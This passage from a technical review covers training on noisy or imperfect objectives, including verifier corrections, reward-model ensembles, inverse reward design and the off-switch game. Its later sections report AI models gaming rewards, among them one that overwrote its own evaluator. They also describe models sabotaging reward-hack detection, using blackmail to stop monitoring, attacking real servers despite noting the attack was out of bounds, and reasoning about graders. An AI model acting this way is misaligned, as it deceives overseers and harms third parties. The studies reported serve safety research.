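Drawing examples with these probabilities gives the correct gradient on average, so the method takes little more computation than ordinary SGD. Recomputing every loss at each step would be too slow, so Fidon and colleagues use the most recent loss recorded for each example. They prove that for a large enough network and a small enough learning rate, the gradient of the robust loss eventually falls below any chosen level with high probability. Their tests focused on kinds of data that were rare in the training set. On brain scans, the method reduced the interquartile range of accuracy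 scores for two tumour regions by 2 per cent.

This method works poorly when labels are wrong, because mislabelled examples tend to have the highest losses. In the earlier example of 100 similar images, 80 of them correctly labelled, a model that could use only their common features gave the true class a probability of 0.80. With robust weights and β = 1, it gives 0.67. As β shrinks to zero, the probability approaches 0.5 and the effect of the correctly labelled majority disappears.

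Cui and Yu (2023), in *Uncertainty Injection*, optimise a low percentile of the objective instead of the worst case, which they consider too conservative because it may be very improbable. Their network divides a transmitter's power among its users, using imperfect estimates of the radio channels. During training, they draw many possible true channels for each estimate and compute the slowest user's data rate in each case. They then adjust the network to raise, for example, the 5th percentile of those rates. The sampled errors enter after the output layer, so the network never receives them as input and has to learn power allocations that work well across the samples. If they optimised the mean of the samples instead, they would only be estimating the average objective.

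They report power allocation that is significantly more robust to errors in channel estimates. The method requires realistic samples of the errors and a formula for each sample's exact score. Wireless engineers often have both, but designers who train a chatbot on human preferences usually have neither. Percentiles also ignore how bad the excluded cases are. In the two-candidate example, any percentile below the 20th gives θ = 0, and any percentile between the 20th and the 80th gives θ = 1, which ignores the less likely candidate.

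### Ensembles of reward models

When the objective is learned from human preferences, a designer can train several reward models from different random starting points and treat each as a candidate objective. The designer then trains the policy on the models' average score minus a penalty for disagreement, or on their lowest score. Suppose five reward models give an ordinary answer an average of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an odd answer an average of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.9 for the ordinary answer and 0.3 for the odd one, so training no longer favours the odd one.

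Penalising answers on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees helps prevent over-optimisation where the models' errors differ. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that such penalties nearly eliminated over-optimisation under best-of-n sampling, even with 25 per cent label noise. But if raters reward needless length, every reward model trained on their choices may learn to do so. A padded answer could then have an average score of 1.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the penalty would hardly affect it. In *Helping or Herding?*, published the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members shared some errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

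A measurement on language-model judges gives an idea of how much shared errors can matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. If all the judges' errors have the same variance and the same correlation c with one another, k judges are worth

1 / (c + (1 − c)/k)

independent ones. Nine judges worth two votes implies a correlation of about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3. More members therefore help much less than members with different data or different designs. One method of combining judges that allows for these correlations beat majority voting on most benchmarks. In another study, combining judges closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent voting. According to Gupta and Joshi, neither approach has been tested in reinforcement learning.

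### Correcting a verifier's rewards

Known error rates are a form of further information. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use them in two corrections. Let b be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, so that J = 1 − b − m. The backward correction replaces the reward r, which is 1 or 0, with

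(r − b)/J

For b = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. Correct answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. The calculation is the same as for the unbiased loss for wrong labels, and like that loss, the corrected reward becomes very noisy when J is small.

The forward correction multiplies an answer's gradient by m (here 0.2) if the verifier accepts the answer and by m − 1 (here −0.8) if it rejects it. These multipliers average zero for correct answers and −J for wrong ones. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, which raises the probability of correct ones. This version requires only m, which Cai and colleagues estimate during training by sending a sample of the rejected answers to a small language model. If the verifier accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the small model marks 15 of 40 sampled rejections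 as correct, about 150 rejections were mistaken and m is 150/750, or 20 per cent. The estimate assumes that all 600 accepted answers are correct and that the small model is reliable.

Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, but under that assumption the uncorrected gradient already points in the right direction whenever J is positive. The backward correction does change the end point by strengthening the reward relative to a KL penalty, but multiplying β by J would have the same effect. GRPO's normalization would remove this benefit, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore leave the normalization out of the corrected runs. Some of their gains may come from this change, or from how the corrected rewards interact with clipping, rather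 than from removing a bias.

They tested the corrections on random flips and on errors that depended on the format of the answer. In the second test, the verifier accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejected either 5 or 45 per cent of correct ones, depending on the format. A small Qwen model averaged 20.3 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 17.6 after uncorrected training, 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one. The uncorrected run may have been an unusually weak comparison, which would make the gain from correction look larger than it is. J was at least 0.35 for every format, so ordinary training should have improved the model instead of making it worse.

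The gains were smaller with a real rule-based checker. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt. "Second opinion" means that an answer the checker rejected counts as correct if the small model overturned the rejection. The last column uses these overturned rejections only to estimate m for the forward correction.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Second opinion | Forward correction |
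|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over those obtained with the rule-based checker. This advantage disappeared for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama when the models had eight attempts at each problem. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction by El Mansouri and colleagues, which used error rates estimated from a labelled sample, gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

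The forward correction failed when wrong answer keys matched the model's own mistakes. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model with such errors in half of its labels and gave the correction the true error rates. Neither the forward correction nor four other variants of GRPO consistently improved on the basic algorithm, and all five ended 3.1 to 7.3 per cent below training on clean labels. J can be negative for questions with such keys, so the reward for those questions would have to change sign, but a correction based on overall rates changes only the reward's size and zero point. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has tested either of Cai and colleagues' corrections against false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger.

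### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Instead of correcting a reward for known error rates, a system can ask what the designer probably meant by it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the observation that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. They assume that a designer with a given intention chooses a stated reward with probability proportional to

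exp(k × average intended reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

where k is the designer's assumed skill. Bayes' rule then turns the stated reward into probabilities for the possible intentions.

Suppose a robot earns 6 by going around a lawn. Crossing the lawn is worth 3 if the designer wants to protect the grass and 9 if not, and both intentions are equally likely at first. The designer writes a reward that sends the robot around. With k = 1, the probability that the designer wants to protect the grass rises to 95 per cent. With k = 0.1, which represents a more careless designer, it rises only to 57 per cent, because such a designer might have written the same reward by mistake.

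Suppose the robot later meets lava, which was absent from the training environment and isn't penalised by the stated reward. A system that takes the reward literally treats lava as harmless. Under inverse reward design, the stated reward is no evidence about lava, because a penalty for it would have made no difference in training. The probability that lava is harmful therefore doesn't change, whatever the value of k.

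A robot that doubts its objective can still cross the lava. If crossing is worth 8 when the lava is harmless and −2 when it isn't, and going around is worth 6, a robot that maximises the average reward crosses whenever the chance of harm is below 20 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) explains that the planner can maximise the worst-case reward of each state or of a whole path, or compare each state with a reference point. The reference point helps to set the rewards' zero points, which the stated reward doesn't determine.

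In small grid worlds, a robot using the method avoided lava even when it had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor readings. When some cells looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, the robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. Both tests involve systematic errors, in which the stated reward fails outside the conditions it was written for. The method needs a list of possible intentions that includes the right one, and an exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every alternative reward. One approximation treats the stated reward as if the designer had given k demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

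### When doubt is a reason to accept correction

A system that can still learn about its objective doesn't have to act on the average of the possible objectives. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or let a human decide. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the human knows the value of the action and the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

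Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human blocks the action only when it is harmful, letting them decide is worth 7 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the off switch alone. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.3. When the robot becomes 95 per cent sure that the action is good, this limit falls to 0.05. The robot's incentive to let the human decide therefore weakens as its doubt shrinks.

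Critics object that the argument depends on a sound model of how people err. The robot's decision depends on the error rate it assigns to the human, so a robot that wrongly put this rate at 0.4 would bypass a careful supervisor. Behaviour alone may not reveal the right model. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that the same actions fit a person who pursues a goal competently and one who has the opposite goal but consistently acts against it, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't determine which is right. In the lawn example, a designer with k = 1 who wants to protect the grass and one with k = −1 who wants the robot to cross it are equally likely to write the reward that sends the robot around the grass.

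Defenders can reply that a rough model is often enough, since any assumed error rate below 0.3 gives the right decision in the first case. This reply is weaker for a confident robot, whose margin is only 0.05. Designers could also estimate people's error rates from cases where the right answer is known, but this requires reliable labels. Milli and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a robot should look for signs that its model of people is wrong and lean towards obedience. That seems sensible, but part of the safety then comes from a built-in rule instead of the robot's doubt. The argument also concerns systems that calculate with probabilities over objectives. Ordinary training improves a single score and doesn't by itself produce such a system.

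### Paying for better labels and checks

In the two-candidate example, the lowest expected loss that any choice of θ can achieve is 0.64. Checking which candidate is right before choosing θ lowers this to 0.30 if the check is correct 90 per cent of the time, and to 0 if it is always correct.

Zhu and Kang provide the most direct evidence that correcting labels is worthwhile. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries. One person proposed corrections and another checked them, and 372 of the examples needed correcting. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. Models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate on a separately corrected test set. The forward correction didn't reliably help, and left the models 5.1 to 16.3 per cent behind those trained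 on the corrected labels. Few data sets have errors in 62 per cent of their labels, so relabelling will usually improve accuracy by less than this, but a small team can check 600 examples by hand.

Better verifiers have brought smaller gains. The small model that corrected a rule-based checker's false rejections added just under 3 points, and Gupta and Joshi report that it lengthened each training step by 6 per cent. Another combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7 per cent. Training with a verifier that was far more accurate than a standard checker added only 0.8 points.

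When a model can learn to trigger a verifier's errors, there is better evidence for repairing the verifier than for any correction to the gradient, although the repairs were incomplete. In one study, retraining a judge on known triggers prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search then found other triggers that the retrained judges accepted 8.75 to 31 per cent of the time. In another study, replacing a faulty verifier with a trusted one at every tenth step let learning continue, though more slowly, instead of stalling. Preventing collapse required the trusted verifier at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

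Corrections also need some trustworthy labels to measure the error rates. Collecting these can take much less work than relabelling a whole data set. If a verifier wrongly rejects 20 per cent of correct answers, running it on 100 answers that experts have confirmed as correct would estimate that rate to within about 8 percentage points. The same test can show whether the rejections cluster in particular topics or formats. If they do, repairing those cases is likely to achieve more than a correction that assumes the errors are spread evenly.

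## How far can a model trained on an uncertain objective be trusted?

Better labels and checkers remove some errors from an objective, but developers usually find out how much harm the remaining errors did by testing the finished model. A good test score can mislead them because the test may contain the same errors as the training objective, or because another run with the same settings might have produced a model that scores the same but behaves differently elsewhere. A model that has learned to exploit errors in its objective may also misbehave in situations unrelated to its task.

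### Equal scores, different models

Suppose the model f = ax₁ + bx₂ trains on examples in which the two inputs are always equal and the target is twice that value. Every pair with a + b = 2 fits these examples perfectly. Gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. A run that starts at a = 0.4 and b = −0.2 ends at 1.3 and 0.7, and one that starts at −0.3 and 0.1 ends at 0.8 and 1.2. Both get a perfect score on any test set in which the inputs are equal, but they predict 1.3 and 0.8 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.

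D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of corrupted images. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a similar case from reinforcement learning. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and both behaviors earned the same reward until the coin was moved.

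In language models, the seed usually sets both the starting parameters and the order of the training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures the effect of each in models with 300 million parameters, using five runs per condition. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two sources acted independently, the standard deviation when both varied would be about 0.0105. Five runs give only rough estimates, but the pattern agrees with earlier findings that a tiny disturbance can cause most of the variation between runs. Combining the predictions of several such models also lowered the loss, so models with nearly equal losses must have made different predictions.

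*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared runs' predictions directly, using KL divergence. The runs first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. Runs agreed more on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of 50 training runs with models of 14 to 410 million parameters, found that training was highly consistent apart from a few outlier runs. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested grammatical knowledge across three seeds. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on the study's learning score, but a tenth of the gaps exceeded 0.16, and the larger gaps tended to occur on constructions the models had learned poorly.

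Results vary more after fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model on Greek reasoning that differed only in their seed. Their accuracy varied by up to 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the same study. Reinforcement learning can be even more erratic, as in the experiment where five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed.

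Developers can make some use of this variation by averaging the predictions of several runs. Farina, Phillips and Richmond (2021), in *Intrinsic uncertainties and where to find them*, treat the starting parameters, the training settings and when training stops as separate sources of uncertainty. On a small data set of house prices, they measured how badly the predicted probabilities fitted new data, so a lower score is better. The score was 5.7 with five different starting points, 6.0 with parameters taken from different points in a single run, and 3.5 with both. These scores varied widely between splits of the data.

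Agreement between training runs doesn't show that their predictions are right, because a label that stays wrong throughout training can shift every run in the same way, whatever its seed. An ensemble of those runs would then show almost no uncertainty about a wrong answer.

### Do equivalent solutions merge in large networks?

Training runs can also end with very different parameters but identical behaviour, because reordering the units of a hidden layer leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of w units has w! orderings, and the total for the network is the product across layers. For LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, Glukhov counts 120! × 80! × 10! equivalent solutions. The 10! should not be included, because each of the ten output units stands for a particular digit and swapping them would change the answers. The remaining 120! × 80! is still far larger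 than the number of atoms in the universe.

Glukhov's conjecture is that noise makes these solutions run together. Training with a noisy objective keeps the parameters moving within a region around each solution, and by his approximation the region's volume is proportional to

exp(−(n/2) × average of log λ)

where n is the number of dimensions and λ the curvature in each. A network with n units in layers of width w has about exp(n log w) equivalent solutions. Multiplying the two gives a total volume of

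exp(n × (log w − ½ average of log λ))

He argues that this grows at least as fast as the volume of the whole parameter space, because larger networks have more directions with near-zero curvature. The regions should therefore eventually meet, forming connected valleys and ridges along which training moves freely from one equivalent solution to another.

The calculation uses n for the number of units in the count, but in the volume n has to be the number of parameters, which is far larger. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 incoming weights each has a million parameters and 1,000! orderings, or about 10²⁵⁶⁷. Even if each region covered half of the available range in every direction, one region would fill only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the space, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰, and all the copies together would fill less than 10⁻²⁹⁸⁰⁰⁰ of it.

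The final formula also leaves out the learning rate and the strength of the noise, even though without noise the regions would shrink to points and could not meet, however many there were. The volume estimate treats the loss as a parabola, but this approximation fails in the nearly flat directions that the argument depends on.

The conjecture might still hold in a weaker form. Halfway between a network and the copy with two of its units swapped, both units have the same weights, so the network has in effect lost one unit. Losing one unit could do serious harm in a layer of three but may hardly matter in a layer of 3,000. The barrier between neighbouring copies could therefore be low in wide networks, and noise might carry the parameters across it.

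Experiments on aligning networks give some indirect evidence. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa reordered the units of one trained image network to match those of another as closely as possible. For sufficiently wide networks, averaging the two sets of parameters then did not raise the loss, whereas averaging without reordering generally does. Independent runs can evidently find nearly the same solution with its units in a different order, although the paper also gives a counterexample to the idea that they always do. Without reordering, the loss is high on the straight line between the two solutions, which counts against a complete merger at those sizes, though a curved path might avoid the high loss.

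Glukhov proposes a cheaper alignment method, which sorts the units of each layer by a fixed rule and then compares the weights W and W′ of two networks by

Σ(W − W′)² / Σ(W + W′)²

This measure is 0 for identical weights and about 1 for unrelated ones. He states that sorting reliably restores a shuffled and slightly disturbed network, but he gives no measurements, and recovering a shuffled copy is easier than matching two independent runs. He also suggests stopping a retraining run once it comes close to the old network's parameters. That could save time but would also preserve whatever the old network had learned from errors in its objective.

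Even if the regions did merge, moving from one reordered copy of the model to another would not change its answers. To judge reliability, it is more useful to compare models' outputs than their parameters. Two classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate may make exactly the same mistakes or disagree on as many as 20 per cent of inputs, and we cannot tell which from their scores or weights.

### Tests that share the objective's errors

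A model's measured score can rise much faster than its true accuracy if the test uses the same checker as training. The table shows a made-up case in which a model learns to write wrong answers that the checker accepts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 55% |
| Correct answers accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10% | 60% |
| Measured score | 52.5% | 79.3% |

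The score rises by 27 points and the accuracy by 5. New test questions marked by the same checker wouldn't expose the difference. Correcting the score with the checker's original error rates wouldn't expose it either, because that would give a final accuracy of (0.793 − 0.10)/0.85, or about 81 per cent. With the error rates for the trained model's answers, the same formula gives (0.793 − 0.60)/0.35, which is the correct 55 per cent.

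Several of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review found such gaps by adding a second measure. On one set of logic puzzles, models had to infer a rule, but the checker examined only the labels the rule assigned to the examples. The models learned to list the labels instead, and one model did so on up to 74 per cent of the hard puzzles. The training reward and a stricter score separated after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points out of 10. In another study, 43 per cent of the reward gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased the model's answers, which means that much of the gain had come from wording. Phi-4-mini, a small model that could overwrite its own evaluator, eventually did so in 99.9 per cent of cases and solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems.

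The second measure has to make different mistakes from the first, and using a different program doesn't guarantee that. Language-model judges share many errors, and test suites for code often miss the same unusual cases. Models' scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, fell by up to 19 to 29 per cent when it was given 80 times as many tests. On 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an attacker allowed several attempts found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

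Stricter tests can be wrong too, by rejecting correct programs. The original tests for a third benchmark had accepted 15.3 per cent of the programs that its extended tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of that 15.3 per cent were wrong. Someone therefore needs to read a sample of the cases where two measures disagree.

Studies of training on imperfect rewards would be easier to interpret if they reported the checker's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, which may understate the errors that a model learns to exploit. Separate rates for easy and hard problems would also help. One checker without an answer key rejected 0.6 per cent of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49 per cent of those to the hardest quarter.

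A method that sometimes collapses can look healthy on a single seed. If half of all runs collapse, three runs will all look healthy one time in eight. If one run in ten collapses, ten runs will all look healthy 35 per cent of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a collapse. Few groups can afford that many runs with a large model, and a few healthy runs are weak evidence that a method is safe.

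Reports should also give the final score alongside the best one. The best score alone can hide a late decline, like the one in the earlier experiment with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and it tends to be too high because of the optimiser's curse.

### Misbehaviour outside the task

Training on faulty rewards can also damage abilities it didn't target. Gupta and Joshi report that when Llama-3.2-3B trained on mathematics with a noisy verifier, its score on a separate set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

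More worryingly, a model may learn to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code without telling the user also led it to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning could also produce emergent misalignment, and linked it to internal features that represent a badly behaved character.

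*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested whether exploiting a faulty reward has the same effect. Researchers at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, through synthetic documents or hints in the prompt, then trained it on exploitable tasks from Anthropic's training programme. Once it had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent with tools.

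The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The usual explanation is that the model learns something about its own character from cheating only when cheating breaks a rule.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass, and described the available exploits in the prompt. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, including whether the model uses blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frames a colleague for a financial offence. By the end of training, all the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.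 Without inoculation, the five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36, higher than models trained on a version of the tasks they couldn't exploit. With inoculation, the models scored very similarly to those that never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny then tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this view and defended it in debate. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than before, with four runs scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. They suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character. Similar documents did create a new association between cheating and a preference for judging actions by their consequences. A model's stated opinion of an exploit is therefore a poor guide to what the model will learn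 from using it.

Their statistics are more careful than most because they compare whole training runs instead of treating each test answer as separate evidence. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so if the documents had made no difference, a division as extreme as the one they observed would have a probability of 1/126, or about 0.008. But the result comes from one model and one set of tasks.

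Inoculation can also limit the cheating itself. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly every time when the training prompt contained a sentence encouraging it, and almost never after researchers removed that sentence. This result is good if nothing in later use resembles the training prompt.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can give few misaligned answers to standard questions but many more when a prompt resembles its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90 per cent insecure code in the mixture, at most 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions and 2.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. When a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rates were 22.3 and 31.2 per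 cent with only 20 per cent insecure code. Further training on up to 10,000 good conversations left a similar weakness. After inoculation prompting, prompts that looked like the inoculation could trigger misbehaviour even if they meant the opposite.

These experiments used fine-tuning on bad examples, not reinforcement learning with a faulty reward. The models still misbehaved, but less often, when they trained on their own outputs, as models do in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model behaved well in chat but not as an agent, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to fine-tuning.

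How often exploiting a reward leads to wider misbehaviour is much less certain. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b on exploitable coding tasks, which raised its cheating rate on a separate set of coding problems from 3 to 38 per cent. The model did only slightly worse on broader tests of misalignment. It lied more, but it also lied more after training on tasks it couldn't exploit, so reinforcement learning itself may have caused part of the increase. Two larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, learned to cheat in many coding environments without becoming broadly misaligned, although fine-tuning on insecure code did make both broadly misaligned.

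The experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. Anthropic's model and Llama had information about the exploits before or during training, whereas the two larger open models had to discover them. A small set of exploits that always work may also teach a model to represent itself as a cheat, while a varied set may teach it only separate tricks. Nobody has yet separated these explanations.

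Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether training a model in good character beforehand protects it. They taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation and never to help with serious harm, and then rewarded it for breaking them. It still learned to cheat on coding tasks, though it cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike those in training. In a separate experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the models with character training gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of these requests, compared with 82 per cent for the original model, but after 120 steps the rates were about the same. The original model also became somewhat more likely to answer harmful requests disguised as code, but hardly more likely to answer plain ones.

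Character training did change how the models reasoned. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34 per cent of its harmful answers. Monitors also caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with character training. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards for breaking rules may have contributed to two incidents in 2026, though their experiments don't establish the cause of either. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. In the other, a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated.

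Models may also learn to recognise when someone is grading them. OpenAI found that, in tests of both ability and alignment, its o3 and later models reasoned more about how a task was scored or supervised as reinforcement learning went on. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader could behave differently without one. Safety tests are therefore more informative if they include realistic tool use and prompts that resemble the training tasks, since a model can pass ordinary chat questions and still misbehave in those settings.
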